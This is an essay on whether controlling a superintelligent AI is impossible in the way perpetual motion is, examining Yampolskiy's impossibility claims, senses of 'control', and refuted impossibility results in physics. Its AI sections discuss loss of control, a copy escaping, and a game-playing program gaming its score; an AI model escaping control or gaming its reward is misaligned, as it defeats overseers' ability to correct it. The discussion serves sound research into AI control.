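# Is Controlling Advanced AI Impossible in the Way Perpetual Motion Is? Impossibility Claims, Their Assumptions and What a Counterexample Would Overturn

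## What does it mean to call control of advanced AI impossible?

Some researchers hold that people will never be able to control an AI system far more intelligent than themselves. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called the task impossible and likened it to "creating a perpetual safety machine," by analogy with perpetual motion. A perpetual motion machine would do useful work forever without fuel, and physicists are about as sure that nobody will build one as they are of anything.

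To say that perpetual motion or control of advanced AI is impossible is to say that no example exists and nobody can make one, so a single genuine example would refute the claim. But accepting Yampolskiy's comparison between the two also means being as confident about AI as physicists are about perpetual motion. Whether the AI claim deserves that confidence depends first on what he and others mean by "impossible" and "control", since writers use both words in several quite different senses.

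### Four senses of "impossible"

Some things are impossible in logic or mathematics. *Impossibility*, a wiki entry by Davis on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, gives the example of a square circle, which cannot exist because its description contradicts itself. Most mathematical impossibilities are less obvious and hold relative to stated rules. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, in *are impossibility proofs possible* (2009), points out that two marks on the ruler make the problem solvable. Wantzel's theorem remains true because it covers only unmarked straightedges.

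An impossibility theorem proves that stated assumptions cannot all hold together, or that no object meets a stated definition. The proof is conclusive only when its assumptions hold, so a writer who applies the theorem to AI also needs a bridging assumption, which is a premise that connects the formal model to real systems. One example is the premise that real AI systems are arbitrary programs.

Perpetual motion is impossible in another way. The laws of thermodynamics, which govern heat and energy, forbid it, although its description contains no contradiction. Uffink, in *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, distinguishes three things physicists have meant by calling such a process "possible": that a given theory allows it, that it is available in the actual world, or that it is available to us. Max Planck and many other nineteenth-century physicists meant the second. On that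 reading, the ban applies to every physical theory, including future ones, and covers forces and materials not yet discovered. That is a bolder claim than any theorem, and no proof within a single theory could establish it.

Uffink's phrase "available to us" covers a weaker sense of impossibility, in which something is beyond our present means. He says the second law would lose its interest for physics and philosophy if it expressed only a human lack of skill or knowledge. This weaker sense matters for AI, however, because a control method that is possible in principle will be of little use if somebody builds a superintelligence before anybody knows how to control one.

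In the last sense, "impossible" describes the speaker's own state of mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, observed in 2008 that people use the word to mean either "Mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" or "I can't see any way to do that", as quoted in Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Yudkowsky admitted that he had always used it in the second way. In the original essay, *On Doing the Impossible*, on the site Read the Sequences, he argues that when people do not understand a field, they search their minds for a solution, find none, and mistake that failure for a fact about the world. Davis makes the same point, writing, "A blank map does not correspond to a blank territory". Yudkowsky recalls that he once ignored the problem of building a friendly AI because it looked obviously impossible,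 and later came to think it was only extremely difficult.

Yudkowsky's contrast case is perpetual motion. Because people understand gears, he writes, they can prove that no collection of gears obeying known physics will run forever. In his wording, a natural-law impossibility fits his two-way split as a proof whose axioms include the laws of physics, so the conclusion is only as certain as the evidence for those laws. Yampolskiy wrote in 2022 that he was aiming at impossibility of the proof kind. His 2024 comparison also requires well-tested laws about intelligent systems that could play the part thermodynamics plays for engines.

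### One instance against any number of failures

Impossibility claims share a logical form, whichever sense of "impossible" they use. "No X has property P" means "every X lacks P". In symbols, ¬∃x (X(x) ∧ P(x)) is equivalent to ∀x (X(x) → ¬P(x)). The claim is therefore universal, and a single counterexample, an X that has P, refutes it.

To call control of advanced AI impossible is to claim that no advanced AI design can be controlled, so a single controllable design would refute it. The opposing claim, that some design can be controlled, can still be true after a hundred designs have failed, because an untried design might work. Failures would refute that claim only if they covered every possible design, and nobody can list every possible AI design.

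Mathematics supplies a famous case. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that, for any n greater than 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power: at least four fourth powers to make a fourth power, five fifth powers to make a fifth, and so on. The conjecture stood for about two centuries. Then Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's conjecture on sums of like powers*, exhibited four fifth powers that do the job:

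27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Euler conjectured that, for n greater than 2, at least n positive nth powers are needed to add up to another nth power. Lander and Parkin refuted this with one counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, in which both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Their report was two sentences long. It gave the result of a direct search on a CDC 6600 computer and named the conjecture it refuted. The conjecture was false no matter how many earlier searches had found no counterexample. A counterexample refutes a claim in its full generality, but a narrower version may still be true. Euler was right for n = 3, since two positive cubes never add up to a cube.

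Yudkowsky applied this logic to AI in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes at length. He argues that anyone who says nobody can build a heavier-than-air flying machine, or reach the Moon, is making a claim about every approach anyone has thought of or ever will think of. He writes, "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." Similarly, someone who calls friendly AI theoretically impossible is making a claim about every possible design of mind, including human minds.

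The same asymmetry should worry optimists. "Some design for a superintelligence is controllable" is an existential claim, so a list of failed safety methods can make it less likely but cannot refute it. Someone could assert it for a century without producing such a design, and that failure alone would not prove them wrong.

Lander and Parkin's counterexample is also easy to check. Anyone with pencil and paper can confirm that the numbers are fifth powers and that the sum is right. But people would have to agree on what counts as control before they could recognise a controlled superintelligence.

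### Superintelligence, alignment and control

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Yampolskiy uses a slightly stronger definition in his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, a system superior to all humans in all domains. He distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which traditionally means a system that can perform in any domain where a human can, and complains that people have begun to use the two terms interchangeably.

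An AI system is aligned when it acts on the goals or values its designers or users intend. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) divide alignment into two problems in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Outer alignment means stating the intended goal correctly, and inner alignment means that the system actually pursues the stated goal. A game-playing program that piles up points but never finishes the game is a failure of outer alignment, because its designers rewarded the score when they wanted a completed game.

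Control is people's ability to direct, correct, limit and stop an AI system. It differs from alignment, and a system can have either one without the other. Operators might control a badly aligned system by confining it to a sealed computer and cutting the power when it misbehaves. A perfectly aligned system might do everything people want even though nobody could stop it if it did otherwise.

That definition is a compromise, because usage varies widely. Yampolskiy collected nearly forty published definitions of the control problem and related problems. Under one, people need only build AIs that "will not do nasty things". Another concerns the human ability to "retain or regain control" of a situation involving an AI, which an off-switch might provide. A more demanding one requires systems of any degree of intelligence to remain "strictly under human control". There is also a global version,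 under which the escape of even one copy of an advanced AI, anywhere and at any time, would count as failure.

Yampolskiy illustrates different meanings of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and stops at a gym because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy notes that the AI is in charge in this last case. He concludes that no definition of control is both safe and desirable, because literal obedience is dangerous and a machine that decides what is good for people leaves them with no say.

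The car that halts on the highway is under control in one ordinary sense. But when Yampolskiy calls control impossible, he means control that keeps people both in charge and safe. The more a definition of control requires, the easier it is to argue that nothing can meet it.

In the strictest usage, control requires prediction. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue that sufficiently general AI systems will behave in ways no formal method can foresee, and infer that "full controllability" is out of reach. They still allow for some "soft controllability", which they hope to get from a mixture of competing AI agents. Their conclusion is compatible with a good deal of control in the everyday sense. A chess player cannot foresee the moves of a program stronger than she is, but she can switch it off.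 Unpredictability alone does not determine whether she could switch off a superintelligence.

### Five versions of the claim

Once "impossible" and "control" can each vary, "controlling AI is impossible" stands for a family of claims. Five of them recur.

- The no-general-checker claim: no single procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it is safe. Melo and colleagues prove a version of this from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about programs that analyse other programs: no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs will always pass a given test of alignment.
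- The no-guarantee claim: nobody can show with certainty that any advanced AI system is safe in the open world. Yampolskiy holds, for instance, that nobody can show a non-deterministic system (one that may answer the same input differently on different occasions) to be always 100% safe.
- The no-design claim: people could not control a superintelligence of any possible design. Yampolskiy writes that the trouble is not a failure to find a safe design, because "no such design is possible".
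- The no-known-method claim: no method available today would produce a controlled superintelligence. In the 2024 interview Yampolskiy observed that the field had no working safety mechanism "or even a prototype for one".
- The not-forever claim: control of a superintelligence might hold for a time but must eventually fail. In the same interview he granted that defenders can "keep up for a while", and added that "you cannot do it indefinitely".

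Yampolskiy supplies the example for four of the five because he believes all of them and moves between them freely. A reader who agrees with the modest remark about missing prototypes can easily think they have also agreed that no design exists.

### Which claims follow from which

The no-design claim is the broadest. If no possible superintelligence is controllable, then no method available today can produce a controlled one, so the no-known-method claim follows. But the no-known-method claim does not imply the no-design claim. In 1850 nobody had a method for powered flight, yet a workable aeroplane was possible. The no-known-method claim could also be true today and become false next year if someone found a method.

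People get the no-general-checker claim wrong most often, because it sounds so much like the no-design claim. It rules out a checker that gets every program right, so it holds if each checker gets at least one program wrong. The no-design claim holds only if every superintelligence is beyond control.

The halting problem, on which much of this work rests, shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. It is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Yet anyone can see that a program that prints one word and then stops will stop. Lipton tentatively suspects that halting may be decidable in most of the cases people care about. Yampolskiy accepts the equivalent point for simple AI. He writes that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program line by line with today's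 tools, and that it is fully controllable and safe.

Melo and colleagues use this observation to construct aligned systems from a finite set of basic models and operations, each proven to have the desired property and to preserve it when combined with the others. Any system built from this set is then aligned, and there are infinitely many such systems, even though no checker could sort all programs into aligned and misaligned. The no-general-checker claim therefore implies neither the no-design claim nor the no-guarantee claim.

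That falls well short of refuting the no-design claim. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a computable test of acceptable output, but writing that test is the outer alignment problem, arguably the harder half of alignment. They also don't show that any system built their way would be superintelligent. Someone could still defend the no-design claim, but they would need an argument about superintelligences in particular, which a theorem about all programs does not provide.

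The no-guarantee claim does not imply the no-design claim either, because a system can be safe without being provably safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues for strong limits on verification but grants this point. It claims that for any formal framework rich enough to reason about an AGI, some alignment properties are true but unprovable within that framework, so the AGI can be safe even though the framework contains no proof of it.

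The no-design claim nearly implies the no-guarantee claim. If no superintelligence can be controlled, nobody can soundly prove that one is under control. But a superintelligence might still be safe without being under control, and Yampolskiy concedes that losing control to AI need not mean catastrophe. Even for superintelligence alone, the inference needs the further premise that safety requires control.

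Yampolskiy (2022) concludes that less intelligent agents "cannot permanently control" more intelligent ones, and in the next sentence denies that any safe design exists. If only permanent control counts as control, the second claim follows from the first and the two are nearly equivalent. But if fifty years of reliable control would count, the second claim rules out a design that the first allows.

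## Why do scientists treat some things as impossible without absolute proof?

Physicists rule out perpetual motion even though nobody has proved it impossible in the way Wantzel proved that compass and straightedge cannot trisect every angle. They do so for two reasons. First, many people have tried to produce it or have looked for it where it ought to show up, and it has never appeared. Second, the assumptions of a theory that has made many successful predictions entail that it cannot happen.

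A record of failed attempts and a theory that rules out success are each fairly weak support alone. The record covers only what people tried, and they may all have missed the same approach. The theory may be wrong under conditions nobody has tested. Together they are much stronger, because the theory explains why the attempts failed and implies that untried ones would fail too, while the failures are some evidence that the theory holds where it matters.

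### Perpetual motion and faster-than-light travel

A perpetual motion machine of the first kind would put out more energy than it takes in. Inventors have designed such machines since at least the twelfth century, often as wheels with shifting weights meant to keep one side heavier, and none has worked. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining proposals for them. The Academy had this record of failure and the mechanics of its day to go on, but physicists did not state the conservation of energy as a general law until some seventy years later. Under that law, energy changes form but its total stays the same, which rules out every machine of this kind, whatever its parts. The law also gives correct results for chemical reactions, engines and nuclear decays.

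A perpetual motion machine of the second kind would conserve energy. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) describes it as a device that runs in a cycle, takes heat from a single reservoir and produces a net amount of work. An example would be a ship that drove its propellers with heat drawn from the sea and left only colder water behind. Claimed examples need to be checked closely against this definition, because a device with a hidden store of something cold can turn heat into work for a while without breaking any law, by using up the cold.

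Part of the evidence against this second machine is the everyday observation that heat flows from hot things to cold ones and never back by itself. The theory began in 1824, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot looked for a limit on heat engines that would hold "independent of any mechanism or any particular agent" (quoted in Duncan, *Why Do We Believe in the Second Law?*). In modern terms, an engine working between a hot source at absolute temperature T₁ and a cold sink at T₂ can convert at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat it absorbs into work. Between 500 and 300 kelvin that is 40%. With only one reservoir the two temperatures are equal and the fraction is zero, so the ship's engine can do no work. Steam engines gave physicists their first clear view of the law, but the law does not depend on them. *Second Thoughts on the Second Law* (2018) compares them to the telescopes that revealed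 Jupiter's moons.

Ludwig Boltzmann later explained the second law statistically. The molecules of a gas have vastly more ways to be evenly mixed than to be sorted into a hot half and a cold half, so molecules moving at random almost always end up mixed. The chance of finding 100 molecules all in the left half of their box at a given moment is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, and it is far smaller for a litre of air, which holds more than 10²² molecules. The law therefore allows exceptions in principle, but Yudkowsky argues in *Perpetual Motion Beliefs* that this doesn't justify expecting one. A smashed egg might in principle reassemble itself, but the probability is so close to zero that a reasonable person has to expect it to stay smashed.

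Physicists trust the second law of thermodynamics about as much as they trust anything, yet they disagree about why it is true. Uffink records Einstein's lifelong conviction that nobody would ever overthrow thermodynamics, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington's warning that a theory at odds with the second law can only "collapse in deepest humiliation". But Duncan points out that more than 130 years of attempts to justify the law have produced no single argument that is clearly satisfactory. The reason the law holds affects where a challenger should look for a counterexample. If the law is a generalisation from experience, Duncan suggests, it might break down under extreme conditions, as Newton's law of gravitation does. If it follows from statistics, a challenger should look for a system whose molecules do not move through their possible arrangements in the usual way.

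The claim that nothing can travel faster than light has the same two supports. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS*, list earlier tests on neutrinos, which are nearly massless particles that pass easily through rock. One accelerator experiment could have detected a departure from the speed of light of 4 parts in 100,000. Another, MINOS, measured a speed 5.1 parts in 100,000 above that of light, with an uncertainty of 2.9, so the excess was less than two standard errors from zero. Neutrinos from a star that astronomers saw explode in 1987 gave a far stricter limit of 2 parts in a billion, though at much lower energies.

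In Einstein's special relativity, a body of mass m moving at speed v has energy mc²/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. This energy grows without limit as v approaches c, an effect accelerator operators see every day. The protons that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used to make OPERA's neutrinos had an energy of 400 GeV and moved about 2.7 parts in a million slower than light. With twice the energy, they would still have been 0.7 parts in a million slower. *The limits of science* (2025) calls the speed of light a hard limit, unlike a human limit that more fuel or cleverness might overcome. It applies this limit to bodies moving slower than light, which cannot accelerate to light speed. To exclude particles that have always been faster than light, physicists need a further assumption, usually that effects never come before their causes.

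### Whittaker's postulates of impotence

*No-way physics* (Crease, 2007) quotes the mathematician Edmund Whittaker, who called claims of this sort "postulates of impotence". Such a postulate asserts that something cannot be achieved, although there may be "an infinite number of ways of trying to achieve it". Whittaker described it as "the assertion of a conviction" that every attempt must fail, not the direct result of any finite number of experiments. Watching a thousand machines fail would not prove that every other possible machine must fail too.

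Eddington had claimed that physicists could deduce the exact constants of nature by pure reasoning from qualitative assertions, including postulates of impotence. McConnell (1958), in *Whittaker's correlation of physics and philosophy*, reports that Whittaker rejected Eddington's view that the fundamental laws are wholly subjective, because people had come to believe these postulates through countless experiments. So experiments can persuade people of a postulate of impotence without proving it.

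Whittaker also saw that a postulate of impotence can serve as an axiom. He thought thermodynamics was already a set of deductions from such postulates, and that every branch of science might one day take the same form, as geometry does in Euclid. Using a postulate this way greatly increases the evidence for it, because each deduction can be tested. In 1849 the engineer James Thomson noticed that water expands as it freezes and can therefore lift a weight. He reasoned that somebody could build a perpetual motion machine out of ice unless pressure lowered water's freezing point, and he calculated a drop of about 0.0075 °C per atmosphere. His brother William, later Lord Kelvin, confirmed the effect in the laboratory, which gave evidence about every possible engine, including those nobody had thought of.

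### Maxwell's demon and the search for loopholes

Crease is interested in serious physicists, not the frauds and naive inventors who have kept trying to violate the laws of thermodynamics. These physicists treat a declared impossibility as a challenge and make the theory clearer by looking for a way around it. In 1926 Werner Heisenberg was telling colleagues to give up on observing classical properties such as an electron's position. Pascual Jordan replied that a microscope cooled to absolute zero should be able to measure the position exactly. Crease thinks this objection pushed Heisenberg to consider how an instrument disturbs what it observes, which led him to the uncertainty principle, a limit on how precisely anyone can know a particle's position and momentum at the same time.

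James Clerk Maxwell proposed the most famous loophole. He imagined a sealed box of gas divided by a partition with a tiny door. A small creature, later called Maxwell's demon, watches the molecules and opens the door so that fast ones collect on one side and slow ones on the other. One side heats up and the other cools, although nobody has done any work on the gas. An engine running on the temperature difference would be a perpetual motion machine of the second kind. Nothing in the mechanics of single molecules seems to rule out this sorting.

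In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a box containing one molecule. The demon slides in a partition, finds out which side the molecule is on, and lets the molecule push the partition like a piston towards the empty side. The molecule draws heat from its surroundings as it pushes, and the demon gains work of up to kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Repeating the cycle seems to yield unlimited work from a single source of heat. Szilard concluded that some part of obtaining or using the information must offset this gain, and he looked for the offset in the act of measuring.

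Physicists now usually explain the demon's failure by its need to erase its memory. The demon has to record one bit, left or right, and a machine that works in a cycle must return its memory to the starting state. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. His colleague Charles Bennett later showed that measurement can in principle be done without releasing heat. The demon gains at most kT ln 2 of work from each molecule and needs at least that much to erase the bit, so it never produces net work. A demon with a huge blank memory could run for a while without erasing anything, but it would be using up blank memory much as the device with the hidden cold store uses up its cold.

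Some philosophers, notably John Earman and John Norton, have objected that the usual arguments for Landauer's principle assume the second law, so the principle can hardly prove the law. The objection is fair if anyone offers the failure of Maxwell's demon as independent proof. But physicists did learn from the puzzle that they must account for information in any machine that sorts molecules, which they had not known when Maxwell posed it.

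### What a contrary observation refutes

The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on the difference between refuting a theory and verifying it. According to Popper (1934), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, scientists deduce predictions from a theory and test them. A false prediction shows that the theory is false, but a theory whose predictions turn out true has passed only for the time being, since a later test may still refute it. Impossibility claims fit this account well, since a single working perpetual motion machine would refute the claim that such machines are impossible.

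Somebody still has to decide, though, that the wheel really works. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1954 in English translation), had already argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis H, the physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics. If the predicted observation fails to appear, either H or at least one of the assumptions is false, but, in Duhem's words, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

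Duhem's main example is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with assumptions about how transparent materials attract and repel the projectiles, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light is slower in water. Most physicists took this to refute the projectile theory. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted only the combination of the theory and the assumptions, and that anyone who cared enough could have kept the projectiles by changing the assumptions about the materials. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the source of an illness from symptoms across the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take out each wheel and inspect it. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers call the result the Duhem–Quine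 thesis.

When evidence contradicts a theory, changing an auxiliary assumption to save the theory is good science if the new assumption can itself be tested. Popper knew that the thesis could seem to let scientists save any theory this way, and answered that falsifiability concerns only the logical relation between a theory and a possible observation. A brick that rises when released contradicts Newton's law of gravitation, but a physicist who sees one should look for a hidden string before giving up the law. In the 1920s physicists found that electrons from certain radioactive atoms carried away less energy than the atoms lost. Niels Bohr was ready to give up strict conservation of energy, but in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle was taking the missing energy. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. In 2011 neutrinos seemed to break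 another prohibition by travelling faster than light.

### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

OPERA was a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, built to study how neutrinos change from one type to another. It received a beam of them from CERN, 730 km away through the Earth's crust, a trip that takes about 2.4 milliseconds at the speed of light. The team timed the trip with atomic clocks and satellite signals and measured the distance to within 20 cm. In September 2011 it announced that the neutrinos were arriving 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. *National newspapers react to claim that neutrinos move faster than light* (*Physics Today*, 2011) gave that figure with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4. Light travels about 18 metres in 60.7 nanoseconds, so the neutrinos seemed to be travelling faster than light by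 roughly 25 parts in a million.

Combining the two uncertainties gives 10.1 nanoseconds, so the effect was significant at 6.0 standard deviations. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery at five. If the apparatus was working as described, random scatter would produce an early arrival this large about once in a billion tries.

The team was cautious about its result. Its spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, said in CERN's press release that months of checks had found no instrumental cause, but that the potential impact was too large to draw immediate conclusions. Evidence from the 1987 supernova also gave reason to doubt the result. If the supernova's neutrinos had outrun light by the same margin, they would have reached Earth about four years before the light did, but they arrived within hours of it. Someone could still have defended the result, in the way Duhem described, by supposing that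 only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light, since OPERA's had over a thousand times as much energy as the supernova's.

One early worry was the length of the proton pulses that produced the neutrinos. Each lasted 10.5 microseconds, so the team could not match a neutrino to its moment of departure and had to compare the overall shapes of two distributions. In October and November, CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long. OPERA caught 20 usable neutrinos, which also arrived early. The test ruled out pulse length as the source of error, but it used the same clocks and cables as before.

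An 8.3 km optical fibre carried the satellite time signal from the surface down to OPERA's master clock. When the team remeasured its delay in December 2011, it was 73.2 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February, Adam and colleagues report, the team had traced the difference to a badly connected optical cable. Less light was reaching the receiver, so its electronics responded late, which made the neutrinos' flight time seem shorter than it was. When the cable was properly connected, the delay returned to its earlier value. The team also found that the master clock's oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts in a million, which had partly offset the effect of the cable.

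Physicists then used cosmic rays to work out how long the cable had been loose. A second detector, LVD, was about 160 metres from OPERA, and some particles from cosmic rays crossed both nearly horizontally. The difference between the times the two detectors recorded had jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, by an amount that matched the fibre delay. The fault had therefore affected the timing of every neutrino in the original analysis.

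Other detectors also found no sign that neutrinos travel faster than light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported on seven neutrinos from the short-pulse beam, recorded by a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system. All seven were consistent with the speed of light. In June 2012 CERN announced that Borexino, ICARUS, LVD and OPERA had all now measured speeds consistent with that of light. In OPERA's corrected analysis of its original data, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of 7.4 and about 8 nanoseconds, so there was no detectable difference from light. CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, said "it is what we all expected deep down".

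### How much one surprising result should count

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows why physicists could reasonably expect a mistake before anyone had found it. Take two illustrative inputs, chosen for the arithmetic and not measured by anyone. Before the announcement, let the probability that neutrinos travel faster than light be 1 in 100 million. Let the probability that an experiment this complicated contains an undetected systematic error big enough to imitate the effect be 1 in 100. Suppose for simplicity that either one would produce the early arrival. Then

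P(faster than light | early arrival) ≈ 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻²) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result makes faster-than-light neutrinos a hundred times more probable than before, but the probability is still only one in a million. The six standard deviations barely affect this calculation because they show that chance is a poor explanation, and nobody's doubts were about chance. The one-in-a-billion figure is the probability that chance would produce such a result if the equipment were working properly, with the cable plugged in.

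The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Someone who began by giving faster-than-light neutrinos 1 chance in 10,000 would end at about 1%, which would justify excitement. Agreement between experiments that could not share a mistake raises the probability most. If each new experiment has its own 1 in 100 chance of a misleading error, each agreeing result multiplies the odds by about 100. With the original inputs, four such experiments, counting OPERA, would bring the probability to one half, and a fifth would bring it to 99%. The November run with short pulses contributed much less than a factor of 100, because it used the same fibre. ICARUS had separate timing, and by the same arithmetic its one contrary result brings the probability back down to roughly 1 in 100 million.

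If someone gives a claim a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it. Duncan warns believers in the second law against that position. He writes that if they can't say what evidence would count as a genuine challenge, they are holding the law as a matter of faith. The OPERA physicists could say that they would have changed their minds if detectors with independent clocks had recorded the same early arrival.

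Unlike Lander and Parkin's sum, OPERA's result took nearly nine months and three other detectors to check, and it turned out not to be a counterexample. A single case refutes an impossibility claim only if it holds up when checked.

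## What fell when accepted impossibility claims were refuted?

The OPERA experiment's faster-than-light neutrino result disappeared once the team found a loose cable. Other counterexamples have held up, and researchers then had to work out what they had been wrong about. In three of the four episodes below, they had applied a valid theorem too widely, and in the fourth, many of them had relied on an unproven conjecture.

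### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of a measurement result. Two electrons prepared in the same way can give different results, and the theory does not explain why. A hidden-variable theory would add further facts about each electron that settle every result in advance, so quantum probabilities would only reflect our ignorance of those facts. In a 1932 book on the mathematics of quantum mechanics, John von Neumann offered a proof that no such theory could reproduce the quantum predictions.

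In quantum mechanics, two measurable quantities A and B can be added to make a third, A + B, and the average result for A + B always equals the average for A plus the average for B. Von Neumann's proof assumes that this also holds for electrons that share the same hidden variables. Those electrons all give the same result when the same quantity is measured, so their average is that result, and the value of A + B has to equal the value of A plus the value of B.

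Electron spin, which experimenters measure with a magnet, shows how strong this assumption is. In suitable units, measuring spin along the x direction gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it along y. The quantum observable for the sum of the two is √2 times the spin along the direction halfway between x and y, so measuring it gives +√2 or −√2. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. No hidden values can therefore satisfy the assumption, and von Neumann's conclusion follows.

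The averages still add up, even though the individual values cannot add up for any single electron. Suppose every electron has spin +1 along x. Measurements along y give +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the averages are 1 for x and 0 for y, which sum to 1. Measurements of the combined quantity give +√2 about 85% of the time and −√2 about 15% of the time, which also averages to 1.

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, found the gap in von Neumann's proof in 1935. She argued that he had good reason to assume additivity for ordinary quantum averages, but none to assume it for groups of electrons sorted by their hidden variables. Assuming it there, she argued, came close to assuming the conclusion. Few physicists noticed her argument. Hermann had no working hidden-variable theory to show them, and she did not think quantum mechanics needed one.

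David Bohm published such a theory in 1952, developing an idea that Louis de Broglie had proposed in the 1920s. John Bell later wrote that in 1952 he "saw the impossible done". In Bohm's theory every particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. The theory gives the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics for particles moving much slower than light. The result of a spin measurement depends partly on where the particle starts and partly on how the experimenter turns the magnet. Measuring along x, along y and halfway between them takes three different orientations, so the three results need not add up.

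In his own diagnosis, published in 1966, Bell pointed out that measuring the sum requires a separate experiment, so nobody does it by adding the results of measurements along x and y. *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (Laudisa, 2013) recounts that Bell also found unreasonable demands in several later proofs against hidden variables, although those proofs assumed less than von Neumann's. Bell thought these demands, none of which Bohm's theory meets, seemed reasonable only "when results of measurement are loosely identified with properties of isolated systems".

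Historians and physicists still dispute what von Neumann meant to prove. Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that he never claimed to exclude every hidden-variable theory. On this reading, he showed that such a theory could not treat the observables of quantum mechanics as properties that particles have before measurement, and Bohm's theory does not treat them that way. Dennis Dieks defended a similar reading in 2017. David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack replied in 2018 that Hermann and Bell had understood von Neumann correctly and that he had missed the gap in his argument. All four accept that the conclusion follows if additivity holds. They disagree about whether von Neumann or his readers drew too broad a conclusion from the proof.

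Physicists gave up the belief that hidden variables of any kind are impossible, and Bell replaced it with a narrower impossibility claim. He had noticed that in Bohm's theory a measurement in one place can instantly affect a particle far away, and he asked whether every hidden-variable theory must have this feature. His 1964 theorem showed that no hidden-variable theory can reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics while satisfying two assumptions, which *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) sets out. The first is locality, which means that each result depends only on the local measurement setting and on causes in the particles' shared past. The second is that experimenters can choose their settings independently of the hidden variables.

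The simplest version of the argument needs little algebra. Alice measures one of two quantities, a₀ or a₁, on her particle, and Bob measures b₀ or b₁ on his, far away. Suppose hidden variables give each quantity a value of +1 or −1. Then

a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁)

One bracket on the right is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2 and its average cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to 2√2 (about 2.83), and experiments that closed all the major loopholes have confirmed that the average can exceed 2. The theorem doesn't rule out Bohm's theory, because that theory isn't local.

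### Coleman and Mandula's theorem and supersymmetry

In physics, a symmetry is a change that leaves the laws the same. Some symmetries concern space and time, such as moving or rotating an entire experiment. Others are internal and exchange one kind of particle for another, as in the approximate symmetry between protons and neutrons. In the 1960s physicists tried to combine space-time and internal symmetries into one larger symmetry that would group together particles with different spins.

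Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967 that this merger could not work. They assumed that the theory obeys special relativity, that it has finitely many types of particle below any given mass, that particles scatter off one another at almost all energies, and that the scattering varies smoothly with energy and angle. Under these assumptions, a theory can have both kinds of symmetry, but no symmetry can mix them.

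A collision between two particles illustrates the argument. Conservation of energy and momentum already fixes almost everything except the angle at which the particles leave. A symmetry that mixed internal changes with motion through space would add another conserved quantity, and the particles could then leave only at certain angles. But scattering that varies smoothly with angle cannot occur at only a few angles, so the particles would not scatter at all, which contradicts the assumption that they do.

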